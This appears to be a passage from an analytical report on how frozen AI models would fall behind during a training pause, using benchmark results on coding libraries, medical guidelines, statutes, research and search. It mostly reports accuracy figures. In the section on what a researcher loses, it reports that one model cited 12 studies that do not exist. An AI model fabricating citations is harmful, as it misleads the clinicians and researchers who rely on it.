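A second language model judged whether each program contained any attempt to use the change. The researchers then ran the programs that did, using the right version of the library. The table gives the share of those programs that ran successfully, averaged over the 11 models.

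| Type of change | Description only | With full documentation | With documentation and self-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deprecated or removed function | 46% | 77% | 79% |
| Changed function | 44% | 58% | 68% |
| New function | 38% | 64% | 75% |
| Average | 42.55% | 66.36% | 73.9% |

The averages exclude programs that ignored the change. With only a description, 74.64% of programs tried to use the change, so about 32% of all programs both used it and ran. With documentation, 92.87% tried to use it, and about 62% both used it and ran. The paper reports the gain from reasoning and self-checking as 11.33%, but this is relative to the earlier rate, and the gain is about 7.5 percentage points.

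Changes to existing functions, where the name stays the same, were the hardest to handle, probably because the model's stored version of the function conflicts with the documentation. On these changes, giving CodeLlama 13B the documentation cut the share of its programs that ran from 41.9% to 14.3%, but the share rose to 64.2% when the model checked its work. Conflicts between stored and supplied knowledge also occur outside code, and a later section covers them more generally.

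Under the best condition, 195 programs still ignored the change and another 781 attempted it but did not run, together about a third of the total. Of the 195, 42.1% left out what the change required and 16.4% used only the old function. Of the 781, 26.6% had wrong parameters, the most common fault, and another 16% relied on behaviour that the function doesn't have. A language model sorted the failures into these groups, and its labels matched the researchers' on 45 of the 50 failures they checked by hand.

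These models were small or old by the standards of late 2026. The open ones had at most 34 billion parameters, and the only commercial model was GPT-4o mini, which did best overall, with 76.6% of its programs running when it had the documentation. None of the models could run its program, read the error and try again, as a coding agent does. The test was lenient in one respect, since a program that runs may still give the wrong result. The figures are better read as a lower bound for models working without tools than as a forecast for a frozen model from 2026.

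### Agents that can run the code

Two tests from May 2026 more closely resemble how programmers now use models. *SWE-CHAIN* (2026) gives an agent the source code of a Python package and a written specification of its next release. The agent makes the changes, then receives the specification for the following release and must build on its own earlier work. The test covers 155 releases of nine packages. *RoadmapBench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets 115 similar tasks in five programming languages. The median human solution changed about 3,700 lines across 51 files. An agent completes a task only if its code passes the tests for every part.

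| Model | SWE-CHAIN: share of upgrade tests passed | RoadmapBench: share of tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 60.8% | 39.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.5% | not tested |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 51.8% | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.5% | 29.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.3% | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 38.1% | 18.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 20.2% | 10.4% |

Both benchmarks mainly measure how hard the work is and provide little evidence about the effects of outdated knowledge. The agent rewrites the library itself and is given all the source code and a specification of what to build, so it doesn't need to know what the next release looks like. Some of the releases in SWE-CHAIN, such as those of the web framework Flask from 2021 to 2023, are also old enough that the models could have seen the finished code in training. A frozen model should score about as well on these tests in the fifth year of a pause as in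 the first.

A newer benchmark, *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), also kept the libraries fixed. It had 12 models develop software while a simulated user added requests and reported faults. GPT-6 Astra completed 72.1% of the tasks. The study does show that retrying has limits. When a stage failed its tests and the agent received a report of the failure, it got everything working within two revisions only 15.4% of the time, averaged over all the models.

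To isolate the effect of outdated knowledge, a test has to compare similar tasks from before and after a model's cutoff. *DoGBench* (2026) made this comparison for four agents that wrote documentation for software projects. All four scored lower on items dated after their cutoffs, by between 0.3 points (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 3.7 points (Claude Sonnet 4.6). Every confidence interval included zero, and the one for Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran from a 12.8-point loss to a 5.3-point gain, so the results are compatible with no effect or a moderate one. The task is also a mild test of outdated knowledge, because agents can read the code they are documenting.

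Two other designs are more demanding. *Generative Compilation* (2026) built 30 tasks in Rust that require functions whose interfaces changed after the model's cutoff. *NovelAPIBench* (2026) keeps only the tasks that a model fails without information about a new function, then supplies the function's name and parameters, examples, an explanation or the source code to find out which of them the model needs. Running a test like either of these every year on the same frozen agents would directly measure how quickly they fall behind on software. It would also supply the yearly rate of change that was assumed in the previous section's formula.

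Without such a test, the kind of change is the best guide to how an agent will cope. If maintainers remove a function or rename a parameter, the program fails, and the agent can read the error, look at the installed library and correct the line. This takes time and computing but seldom makes the agent fail the whole task. If maintainers change a default, the program still runs, so the agent has no reason to check for the change. If they add a better function, the agent may never find out that it exists, because the old method still works. Cipollone and colleagues make the related point that agents write hundreds of library calls in a single pass and consult the documentation only when they notice a gap.

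Agents that operate websites and desktop programs have one advantage in that they read the current screen before each click, so a button that has moved should cause little trouble. Changes in what a button does are riskier. If a retailer redesigns its returns process so that "confirm" also closes the order, an agent that relies on the old meaning could close an order by mistake without getting an error message.

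### Whether assistants slow the adoption of new libraries

If assistants mostly write code that uses libraries they already know, new libraries could have trouble finding users. A programmer asks for a web server, the assistant uses the most common framework from its training data, and the programmer accepts it. A better framework released after the cutoff never comes up. The code goes online and becomes training data for the next model. Each round makes the established framework look more popular than it otherwise would.

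The studies of outdated code support the first half of this account. The models that Wang and colleagues tested often completed code with deprecated functions, and the newer models in *LibEvoBench* used common functions when they hadn't learned the right one. Neither study tracked the libraries afterwards, so they don't show that assistants change which libraries people adopt.

Programmers also seem to have been slow to update their code long before they had AI assistants. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which programmers eventually replaced only 22% of outdated calls. If people ignore most releases anyway, an assistant that does the same may change little. Assistants could also speed up updates, since an agent that upgrades a project in an afternoon removes one of the main reasons for putting the work off.

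The clearest evidence that agents can overcome unfamiliarity with a library comes from *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Strong models wrote 15 new libraries from scratch, and three weaker agents used them to solve 242 programming problems. The score rewarded programs that passed their tests and were short. The agents scored 46.6 with established human-written libraries, 48.9 with libraries written by Claude Opus 5.5, which they could not have seen before, and about 34 with no library.

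But the researchers had told the agents which library to use and to read its documentation. In ordinary use the assistant often chooses the library itself, and a preference for familiar libraries would affect that choice. The new libraries were also more familiar than they might seem, because in 11 of the 15 tasks the models that wrote them reproduced the design of an established library. Even when told which library to use, the agents underused both new and established libraries and rewrote features that the libraries already provided.

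A pause would probably strengthen the feedback. At present, a successful new library enters the training data within a year or two, and the next generation of assistants starts suggesting it. During a pause, a library released after the cutoff would stay out of every assistant's weights until the pause ended. Its users would have to name it in their instructions or rely on a search tool to find it, while assistants kept writing code that uses the older libraries. When training resumed, several years of public code would lean towards whatever was popular when the pause began, and developers might have to give newer code more weight to correct for this.

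### Writing for a fixed set of models

A pause would help library maintainers by keeping models the same. Today, a maintainer who tunes a library's documentation to current assistants may have to start again when the next ones come out. If the same five or six models remained in use for years, maintainers could test each library release against all of them before publishing it, much as web developers test a page in the main browsers.

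Orlanski and colleagues tried a version of this by having GPT-6 Astra sketch the programs that people would write with its library before designing it, include examples that run, and test the design on other agents. The score rose by a modest 2.3 points, but the result still fell just short of the human-written libraries. Programs written with the new libraries were 6.8% simpler by the study's measure. The libraries also shared fewer names with established ones than before, so copying familiar names does not explain the gain.

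How well an AI agent handles a software upgrade may depend heavily on how maintainers describe the change. *SWE-CHAIN* tested this on a set of upgrades to pytest, a Python testing tool. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 14.8% on a combined measure of completing the upgrade and not breaking anything else when it was given the raw release notes and related developer discussions. It scored 75.5% when it was given a statement of each problem with the expected behaviour and constraints. GPT-5.5 scored 16.3% and 67.6%. Writing release notes in this second form would take maintainers some extra work but would not require further training of the models.

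Maintainers could also choose changes that frozen models handle well. Ashik and colleagues found that models with documentation did better when a deprecated function had a named replacement (77% of programs ran) than when a function kept its name but changed its parameters (58%). A maintainer who wants to change what a function does could therefore add a new function and deprecate the old one. Keeping the old function working would protect programs written by assistants that never look at the documentation, but it would also add to the maintainer's work.

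How much maintainers gain from this depends on the rules of the pause. Under the catch-up rule, maintainers would lose their fixed target, but assistants trained on newer code would need less of their help.

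## New findings in science, medicine and law

Scientific conclusions tend to change over years as studies accumulate, whereas a change of finance minister happens on a single day and is widely reported. Older papers also stay in the training data next to newer ones. Most of what the older papers report remains true, so a frozen model could be a good guide to established science and medicine for a long time. Its mistakes would come from the minority of conclusions that later studies weakened, reversed or limited to certain patients. Laws change on fixed dates, as governments do, but a court still needs the old version of a statute to judge events from the time when it applied.

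### How fast medical evidence changes

Turnover is easiest to measure in medicine, where teams periodically repeat systematic reviews, which assess all the trials on a question together. In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, Shojania and colleagues (2007) estimated how long 100 reviews published from 1995 to 2005 lasted before new evidence became important enough to justify an update. The median was 5.5 years, and 23% of the reviews were out of date within two years.

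That matches a constant yearly rate, like r in the earlier formula for stored facts. A median of 5.5 years gives r = ln 2 / 5.5, or about 0.13 a year, which predicts 22% after two years. Fields that publish a lot change faster. *Systematic online living evidence summaries* (2023) cites a median of just under three years for them, and describes a team that updated a review of animal models of nerve pain after three years and had 11,000 new papers to screen. The table extends both rates to longer periods, assuming they stay constant.

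| Years since the review | Typical medical review overtaken by new evidence | Review in a fast-publishing field overtaken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 21% |
| 3 | 31% | 50% |
| 5 | 47% | 69% |
| 10 | 72% | 90% |

Clinical guidelines, which turn the evidence into recommendations for doctors, go out of date at a similar median age, but few do so in the first few years. *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality Clinical Practice Guidelines* (2001), a study of 17 American guidelines, estimated that a tenth were out of date after 3.6 years and half after 5.8 years. At a constant rate, 35% would have been out of date after 3.6 years. If guidelines still age this way, those that were new at a model's cutoff should mostly stay current through a three-year pause, but many would go out of date in the following three years.

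Important new evidence often leaves a review's conclusion unchanged. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* (2018) followed 682 reviews published in 2010 by Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews. By June 2017, 293 had been updated. Of the 204 updates that pooled trial results for the main outcome, 8 changed the conclusion. *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results* (2010) cites earlier studies in which 3% to 9% of updates had changed results and conclusions.

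Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, collected 16,501 Cochrane abstracts from 2000 to January 2024 and had GPT-4o mini turn each one into a question with a verdict of supported, refuted or not enough information. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the questions more than once, and the verdict had changed for 512 of them (33%).

The difference comes largely from what counts as a change. Judging by the numbers of old and new verdicts, 237 of the 512 questions went from "not enough information" to a clear answer, and 160 went from a clear answer to "not enough information". The other 115 switched directly between supported and refuted, which is 7.5% of the questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once. A frozen model would therefore lack an answer that trials have since provided more often than it would give the opposite of the current answer.

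### The weight of older papers

Models lean towards older findings even before a pause begins, because text about a medical finding takes years to accumulate. Vladika and colleagues counted how often the titles of Cochrane reviews appear in the public training data of OLMo 2, and found that early reviews appear most often and the counts fall almost steadily for later years. A model trained to predict this text learns the majority view, which tends to be the older one because most of the text is old.

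They then asked eight models all 16,501 questions, a set called MedRevQA, without giving them any documents. They scored the answers by F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's verdicts of each kind that are right) and recall (the share of the true verdicts of that kind that it finds). They also scored the 512 questions with changed verdicts (MedChangeQA) separately. They asked five of the models these 512 questions again, this time with the abstract of the first paper that a PubMed search returned.

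| Model | F1, all questions | F1, changed questions, latest verdict | Same, with one PubMed abstract | Answers matching the old verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.9 | 31.1 | 39.8 | 39.4% |
| Mistral 24B | 45.7 | 33.7 | 39.6 | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.3 | 34.1 | 38.8 | 32.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38.7 | 26.0 | 42.2 | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43.8 | 32.2 | 35.4 | 40.6% |

All eight models did worse on the questions whose verdicts had changed, by 3 to 13 points, but this is weak evidence that their knowledge was outdated. They matched the old verdicts 32% to 41% of the time, and random guessing among the three possible verdicts would do so a third of the time. Six of the eight scored higher against the old verdicts than the new ones, but by less than five points, and Llama 3.3 scored 7.4 points higher against the new ones. The models did poorly on these questions generally, perhaps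 because verdicts change most often where the evidence is thin or mixed.

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) reported a clearer result in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*. They wrote 721 multiple-choice questions from pairs of old and new clinical guidelines. Each question offered the current recommendation, the old one, two plausible but invented answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time, the old one 15.1% and the two invented answers together 2.9%. It therefore chose the old recommendation about five times as often as the two invented answers combined.

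The models' accuracy fell roughly linearly as the current guideline got newer, with no sudden drop at their training cutoffs. Guan and colleagues suggest that this is because newer guidelines appear less often in the training text. Another likely reason is that a guideline summarises trials published years earlier, so the training text may include the evidence but not the guideline itself. In that case, a frozen model would do fairly well on guidelines from the first year or so of a pause and worse on later ones, which rest on trials missing from its training text.

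The models were also bad at matching recommendations to years. When Guan and colleagues asked about older guidelines by year, the models were only 25% to 54% as accurate as they were on current ones. A model that applies its newest recommendation to every year will also apply it to years after its cutoff.

### A guideline revised two years into a pause

On 29 March 2024 the World Health Organization (WHO) replaced its 2015 guideline on chronic hepatitis B, lowering the treatment threshold from 20,000 international units of viral DNA per millilitre of blood to 2,000. Suppose a training pause had begun two years earlier, and a doctor asks a frozen model whether to treat a 36-year-old man who has 3,000 units and an above-normal level of ALT, a liver enzyme. Relying only on its training, the model would tend to advise against treatment for now and attribute this to the WHO, without warning the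 doctor that the threshold had changed.

This patient is one of five invented cases that Siepmann, Schneider and colleagues gave GPT-4 within days of the guideline's revision, as reported in *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* (2025). In each case, the old and new guidelines led to different advice. Seven doctors judged whether GPT-4's answers agreed with the 2024 guideline. When GPT-4 had only its stored knowledge, an average of 51% agreed, and most of its advice followed the 2015 version. With the new guideline attached as a file, 91% agreed, and every doctor gave the answer for the man with 3,000 units full marks on every measure. The study is small and tested a model that was already old by 2026, but it shows a model working with a guideline published after its cutoff.

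*Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 newer models on the same step, using 1,709 real guideline revisions. Each model received the old recommendation and the evidence from the new guideline, then wrote an updated recommendation. GPT-5 judged whether the answer reflected the change, whether it was clinically correct, and whether it included every part of the revision.

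Even when given the new guideline, GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model, reflected the change 98.0% of the time, was clinically correct 91.6% of the time and included the whole revision 77.9% of the time. For Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the figures were 90.8%, 80.2% and 58.5%. Two clinicians checked 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers and found 144 incomplete. A recommendation can leave out a qualification and still be sound, but 61 of the 144 were clinically wrong.

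The small model did worst when a new recommendation replaced an old one. It gave the full change in only 41% of those answers, compared with 72% when the guideline dropped a recommendation. When Zeng and colleagues told it to put the new evidence first, old advice remained in 4.3% of answers instead of 5.9%, but the share of complete answers barely changed. Some errors therefore seem to come from difficulty rewriting advice accurately rather than from a tendency to keep the old version. A training pause would leave the rate of these errors where it was when the pause began.

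All of this depends on somebody supplying the right document. In the hepatitis case, the WHO's committee has to notice that new trials justify a lower threshold. A hospital then has to add the 2024 guideline to the documents its model uses and remove the 2015 one, since an outdated document can lead a model to change a correct answer to a wrong one, as in the earlier tests of GPT-5.5. If the hospital misses the revision, the doctor has to know about it and attach the file, but a doctor who already knows the new threshold has little need to ask the model.

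A model with a search tool can do some of this work, but the results were uneven when Guan and colleagues tried it. One set of search tools raised GPT-5's accuracy on current guidelines by 5.6 points, and the other lowered it by 3.2 points. In one wrong answer they examined, the model had found the right guideline but also web pages that conflicted with it.

Noticing that a guideline needs revising is harder still. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* (2026), Knauer, Greß and colleagues gave two models with web search the 2021 version of a German-language lymphoma guideline. In August 2025, while the committee's draft was still confidential, they asked the models what a new version should change. The official revision in October contained 30 substantive changes. OpenAI's o4-mini-high predicted 40% of them and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 37%, counting partial matches as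 half.

o4-mini-high and Gemini found most of the landmark drug approvals and new disease classifications but none of the four changes to radiotherapy. They also tended to present early results as practice-changing, and treated drugs approved in the United States or Japan as standard care in Germany. Of the 26 publications that the committee newly cited, o4-mini-high found three and Gemini one. A committee's choices are partly matters of judgement, so a missed change isn't always an error. A hospital that relied on these two models to track the literature would have missed most of the changes, though newer models may do better.

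### Amended statutes

Legislatures set the exact day a law changes, which makes it easier to test a frozen model for mistakes. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) produced 312 questions on six German statutes, covering areas such as civil law, criminal procedure and income tax. Gemini 3 Pro Preview generated the questions, and a lawyer and two senior law students checked them and rejected more than half.

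Of these questions, 115 depend on amendments made after November 2024, later than the cutoffs of the two models tested on them. In one, a tenant sends an email in February 2025 objecting to the end of a lease. The law required a signed letter until January 2025, when an email became enough. A model that applies the old rule will wrongly answer that the objection is invalid.

The other 197 questions test the opposite mistake, applying today's law to past events. In one, an auditor makes a negligent error in March 2020 that costs a company €1.2 million. Liability was capped at €1 million at the time, but a later amendment raised the cap to €1.5 million, so a model that applies the current law overstates the damages.

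Prior and colleagues compared four set-ups. In the first, the model worked alone, and in the second, it used web search. In the other two, it received sections of the statutes from a database that held every version with its dates. These two set-ups picked the sections differently, but both first read the date of the events from the question and discarded every version not in force on that day. A second model scored the answers, and its scores agreed closely with a legal expert's on a sample. The table gives results for the 115 questions on recent amendments.

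| Set-up | GPT-5.1: right outcome | GPT-5.1: fully correct reasoning | Claude Sonnet 3.7: right outcome | Claude Sonnet 3.7: fully correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 40% | 0% | 24% | 0% |
| Web search | 47% | 3% | 63% | 17% |
| Dated statutes, chosen from the table of contents | 83% | 46% | 83% | 50% |
| Dated statutes, chosen by similarity to the question | 83% | 50% | 87% | 51% |

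Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so a model can reach the right outcome by luck. GPT-5.1's 0% for reasoning is therefore a better measure of what it knew about the amendments. It never declined to answer. Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined 22 times, which lowered its score but would have been safer for a client. The instructions may have encouraged declining, because they told the models to rely only on the legal texts supplied, and the models working alone had none.

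Web search also did poorly on past events. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the right outcome on 35% of the questions about a single older provision when working alone, 64% with web search and about 80% with the dated statutes. GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with web search (47%) than without it (50%), and reached 73% with the dated statutes. With web search, the models scored markedly higher on events after October 2014 than on earlier ones, probably because search engines tend to return the current text of a law.

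These results suggest that a publisher could repair most of the damage a pause does to legal answers, without any training, by keeping a database of every version of a statute with its dates. The database would also remain useful for old cases, which a model retrained on the newest law might handle worse. It would not improve the model's reasoning, which was fully correct only about half the time even when the model had the right text. Court decisions would be harder to file this way, because a judgment can change how lawyers read a statute without changing its text.

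### What a researcher loses

A frozen model lacks the scientific results published and methods invented since its training cutoff, and it loses much of its ability to judge whether an idea is new. Giving it recent papers helps a great deal with the results, less with the methods, and least with judging novelty.

Current models can extract a study's contents well if the researcher knows which study to ask about. Knauer and colleagues gave models the names of 80 landmark cancer studies and asked for details such as the number of patients and the main results. The best model got up to 99.2% of the details right, while small open models got under 20%. Accuracy fell when models had to combine many sources. In the draft updates to the lymphoma guideline, Gemini reported 87% of trial outcomes correctly and o4-mini-high 62%. The accuracy of o4-mini-high dropped from 85% in the first half of its draft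 to 38% in the second, and it cited 12 studies that don't exist.

A frozen model works much better when it reads one paper at a time than when it is asked to summarise five years of a field. A person or a program can also check each extracted figure against its paper before combining the figures. This takes longer than asking for a summary, and the time grows with every year of the pause because a larger share of the relevant literature is missing from the weights.

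New methods are harder to supply because a researcher may not know they exist. If a laboratory publishes a faster way to measure a protein in 2028, a frozen model asked to plan an experiment will propose the older technique. As with superseded library functions, the older technique still works, but the researcher spends a few extra weeks at the bench. If the researcher supplies the new method, the model should usually be able to follow it. *Test of Time* found no loss of accuracy on mathematical questions from papers published after the models' cutoffs, and the coding agents in the previous section used unfamiliar libraries about as well as established ones when told to.

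Laboratory methods may be harder than software for a model to learn from supplied documents. A software library comes with documentation and runs the same way for everyone, while a paper often leaves out details that make a technique work, such as which step tends to fail and what the failure looks like. Scientists learn these details from colleagues and from later papers that use the method. A model trained after the method had spread would have read many of those later papers, and one supplied paper can't replace them all. Supplying worked examples and laboratory protocols would narrow the gap, but somebody would have to collect them.

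An idea is novel if nobody has published it before, and no single document can show that. A frozen model can compare an idea with the literature up to its cutoff, but it may propose as original something that three groups published during the pause. With a search tool, the model can still miss relevant papers. If a search finds any given relevant paper with probability s, and k papers contain the idea, it misses all of them with probability (1 − s)^k, assuming that the misses are independent. With s = 0.7, the model overlooks an idea that appeared in one paper 30% of the time, and one that appeared in three papers less than 3% of the time.

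Search would thus catch fashionable ideas but miss obscure ones, particularly when the earlier paper describes the idea in different words. The models that found only one and three of the committee's 26 new references had a different task, but their results suggest that s can be far below 0.7. Judging whether a new idea matters is even harder, because it depends on which problems the field now considers open. A recent review article can identify some of these problems, though in a fast-publishing field it may be out of date within three years.

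A pause could make duplicated work more common, because thousands of researchers would be asking the same few models for ideas and might get similar suggestions, based on what was new at the same training cutoff. Journals and funders already ask specialists to check whether proposed work is original. During a pause, these specialists would have to keep reading new papers themselves, because a model's summary would leave out whatever its search had missed.

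## Retrieval and search in place of new training

Giving a model the right guideline, statute or manual made up for much of its outdated knowledge in the fields above, but in most of those tests a researcher had already chosen the document. In ordinary use, the model often has to start the search, and software then has to find the right document among millions. If both steps work, a model can stay useful for years with no change to its weights.

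### How retrieval works

Before anyone asks a question, a retrieval system collects documents, either a private set such as a hospital's guidelines or as much of the public web as it can reach. It cuts them into passages and builds an index. A keyword index lists the passages that contain each word. An embedding index uses a small neural network to turn each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar numbers.

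Suppose a user asks in 2029 how much people can earn before paying income tax. The system searches using either the user's own words or a query written by the model, such as "income tax threshold 2029". A search program scores the indexed passages against the query, and often a slower program reorders the best ones. The system copies the top few into the model's input, and the model uses them to write its answer. The embedding and reordering networks have knowledge cutoffs too, but they are small enough that developers could probably retrain them under a cap on computing power.

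In the agent version, the model runs the search itself. It writes a query, reads the results, and repeats until it has enough evidence to answer or uses up its budget. This helps an ageing model because the first results can contain the name of a new law or product, which the model can then use in its second query.

### How much search helps

FreshQA was an early test for search-equipped models. Dai and colleagues describe it as 600 human-written questions, updated weekly, with answers that can change as events unfold. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) combined FreshQA questions with two harder sets into a 144-question test. For the hardest set, experts reworked each question until leading models consistently failed it. The table gives the accuracy of six of the 13 models tested.

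| Model | All questions, no search | All questions, with search | FreshQA questions, no search | FreshQA questions, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 70.1% | 69.4% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0% | 64.6% | 57.1% | 75.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.0% | 51.4% | 49.0% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 16.7% | 40.3% | 44.9% | 71.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 13.9% | 34.7% | 32.7% | 69.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 15.3% | 17.4% | 28.6% | 34.7% |

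Search helped every model, but Gemma gained 2 points and Gemini gained 31. How much a frozen model benefits from search therefore depends on how well it could already use evidence when the pause began.

Results are much better on simpler questions. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, such as a footballer's club, a company's financial figures or the text of a drug label. Without search, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answered 24 of 103 open questions correctly (23.3%). With its own live search, it answered 93.5% correctly. In a second experiment, the researchers gave Luna and six open-weight configurations the same ten search results, always including the correct page, and scores ranged from 85.8% to 95.4%. The figures from both experiments exclude refusals.

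A frozen model with a good search tool should therefore get about nine in ten simple questions about the present right, if somebody has published the answers. Questions that combine several changing facts are harder. Forecasts are also harder, and Dai and colleagues found that forecasting accuracy kept falling even when models were given news articles.

### Deciding to search

In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) tested whether commercial models search when they need to. They wrote 200 general-knowledge questions and 200 questions about facts in news articles from two days in November 2025, which they believed was after the models' training cutoffs. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90% to 92% of the news questions and 1% of the general-knowledge questions. Both got 83% of the news questions right with search, compared with 37% and 24% without it.

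Mistral Small searched on only 20% of the news questions. It was right on 38 of the 39 it looked up, but declined to answer 90 of the 152 it didn't search for. Part of the difference may come from the instructions. The researchers meant to tell all the models to search only for current information or obscure facts, but later found that GPT-5 mini had never received this instruction.

About 58% of the news questions contained a time word, such as a year or "recent", which prompted some of the searches. The researchers scored each model from −1 to 1, adding a point when it searched and answered correctly and generally subtracting one when it failed to search. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.83 to 0.85 on news questions with a time word and 0.57 to 0.58 on those without. A user who asks "What is the tax threshold?" is therefore less likely to get a current answer than one who asks "What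 is the tax threshold this year?"

Facts that have changed should be harder still, because the model already has an old answer and may not search for a new one. Pathirage and Srijomkwan didn't test questions about such facts, and their 90% figure is probably too high for these questions.

The table uses the earlier formula for accuracy over time to show how much this decision matters. It keeps the same mixed-use assumptions, including new events, and also assumes that a search gives the right answer 90% of the time when the model needs newer information and does no harm otherwise.

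| Years since effective cutoff | Questions needing newer information | Accuracy, never searches | Searches on 20% of those questions | Searches on 60% | Searches on 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 81% | 83% | 86% | 89% |
| 3 | 26% | 67% | 72% | 81% | 88% |
| 5 | 37% | 57% | 63% | 77% | 87% |
| 10 | 55% | 40% | 50% | 70% | 85% |

A model that searches on 90% of the questions that need it loses four points between the first year and the tenth, while one that searches on 20% loses 33. The two differ by six points in the first year, so a developer choosing which model to keep in service for a long pause could easily underestimate the harm from searching too rarely.

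Operators can reduce the problem without training by telling the model to look up every office-holder, price and rule, or by having the software search before the model sees the question. But searching every time is expensive and can mislead. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when asked who will be president of the United States in 2075, a model without search correctly declined to answer, while the same model with search ran pointless queries and could end up attempting an answer.

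### Writing the query

Even when a model searches, it may write a bad query. Hu and colleagues list a wrong date among the typical faults. In 2029, a model that assumes the year is 2026 may add "2026" to its query and get pages from 2026. Software can prevent this by inserting the correct date.

Missing vocabulary is harder to fix. *TimeCapsule* (2026) gives an extreme example, a model whose knowledge stops at 1875. When asked about a computer, it connected the word to calculation, then to the statistics of death and disease, and finally described a diseased lung. A model with a search tool could look the word up, but often the user doesn't know the new word either. Somebody who describes a symptom in 2030 won't mention a test invented in 2028, so the model has to find the test by searching for the symptom, which works only if some page connects the two.

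A model's outdated knowledge can also affect its search queries. In August 2026, Walters and colleagues told Luna the date and asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Luna ran one search, limited to PayPal's website, with Chriss's name in the query. It got 18 results, opened none and answered yes, citing an old article. Enrique Lores had replaced him on 1 March. A query for "PayPal chief executive" would have been more likely to return newer pages, since searching for a person's name favours pages about that person.

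### Reading the results

Search engines show a short extract from each page, and models often answer from the extracts alone. Luna did this in 53.6% of its live searches. In the experiment with identical results, the share ranged from 2.6% for gpt-oss-120b to 76% for Qwen3 8B. Answers from extracts alone were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it.

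Another test by Walters and colleagues gives stronger, though still not conclusive, evidence than those figures that reading the page makes the difference. They asked models to check 50 outdated claims about athletes. When Gemma 4 had to find the right page among the search results, it accepted 14 of the 50 claims. When the researchers put the same page in its input, it accepted none. gpt-oss-20b went from 11 of 47 to 1 of 50. Qwen3 8B, the smallest of the three, still accepted 8 of 49 with the page in its input.

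A user or a separate program could catch many of these errors by opening the cited page and comparing it with the answer. In outdated answers, 27 of 33 citations led to a page that contradicted the answer, compared with 6 of 694 in current answers. Checking citations with a separate program would require no change to the model's weights.

On harder questions, most of the trouble comes after the search. Hu and colleagues traced the errors of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by rerunning each failed question with only the documents that contained the answer. If the model then succeeded, they added the other search results back to see whether these had misled it. The main problem was how the models used the documents, especially when other pages contradicted the right one. Failing to find the right page mattered less.

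They then gave GPT-5.4 mini fixed sets of documents of roughly equal length to find out which kinds of misleading page do the most harm.

| Documents supplied alongside the right ones | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70.8% |
| Outdated pages | 64.6% |
| Outdated pages and pages on a slightly different question | 55.6% |
| The same, plus old claims with new dates and invented claims | 43.1% |
| The same, with web addresses hidden | 34.0% |

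Outdated pages did the least harm, and adding more of them made no significant difference. This is encouraging for a long pause, because old pages will inevitably pile up on the web. Old claims with a new date are more worrying, since they defeat the rule of trusting the newest page. The models relied heavily on labels such as web addresses. Swapping the addresses of the right and false pages, without changing the text, cut accuracy by 23.6 points.

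Telling GPT-5.4 mini to judge each document before answering raised its accuracy on the set with false pages and visible addresses from 43.1% to 57.6%. The same step helped Qwen3.8 27B but lowered GLM-4.7 Flash's accuracy from 34.8% to 19.8%. The test has only 144 questions, and the researchers used a program to generate the false pages, so real misinformation may be easier or harder to spot.

### Stored knowledge against the document

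When a document contradicts what a model learned in training, the model may repeat its stored answer or follow the document. Older experiments found different rates of each. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two of them. In a 2021 study, models kept their stored answer 47% of the time after researchers swapped a name in a passage. In a 2024 study, models followed a fluent, coherent passage 96% of the time. The paper attributes the gap to the quality of the passages. In a 2022 study that supplied 50 to 100 passages, models gave the stored answer less than 3.6% of the time.

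Models that follow documents so readily also follow wrong ones. GPT-5.2 answered 89.2% of one set of questions correctly from stored knowledge, but only 33.7% when the input included plausible text that contradicted that knowledge. GPT-5.5 showed the same pattern with the outdated medical documents described earlier.

Reducing a model's trust in documents makes it better at ignoring false ones but worse at accepting new facts. The right balance changes as the model ages. Suppose the model's stored answer is right with probability s and a document is right with probability d, independently of each other. If exactly one of them is right, the odds that it is the document are d(1 − s) to s(1 − d), which favour the document whenever d is greater than s.

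If a fact changes at a rate of 0.2 a year, as in the earlier example of ministers, s is 82% one year after the cutoff, 37% after five years and 14% after ten. After one year, the model should prefer the document only if documents of that kind are right more than 82% of the time. After five years, it should prefer even a source that is right half the time. Training sets how readily a model follows documents, so a frozen model would keep following them as readily as it did at the start of the pause. Operators could still tell it in its instructions how old its knowledge is and which subjects change quickly.

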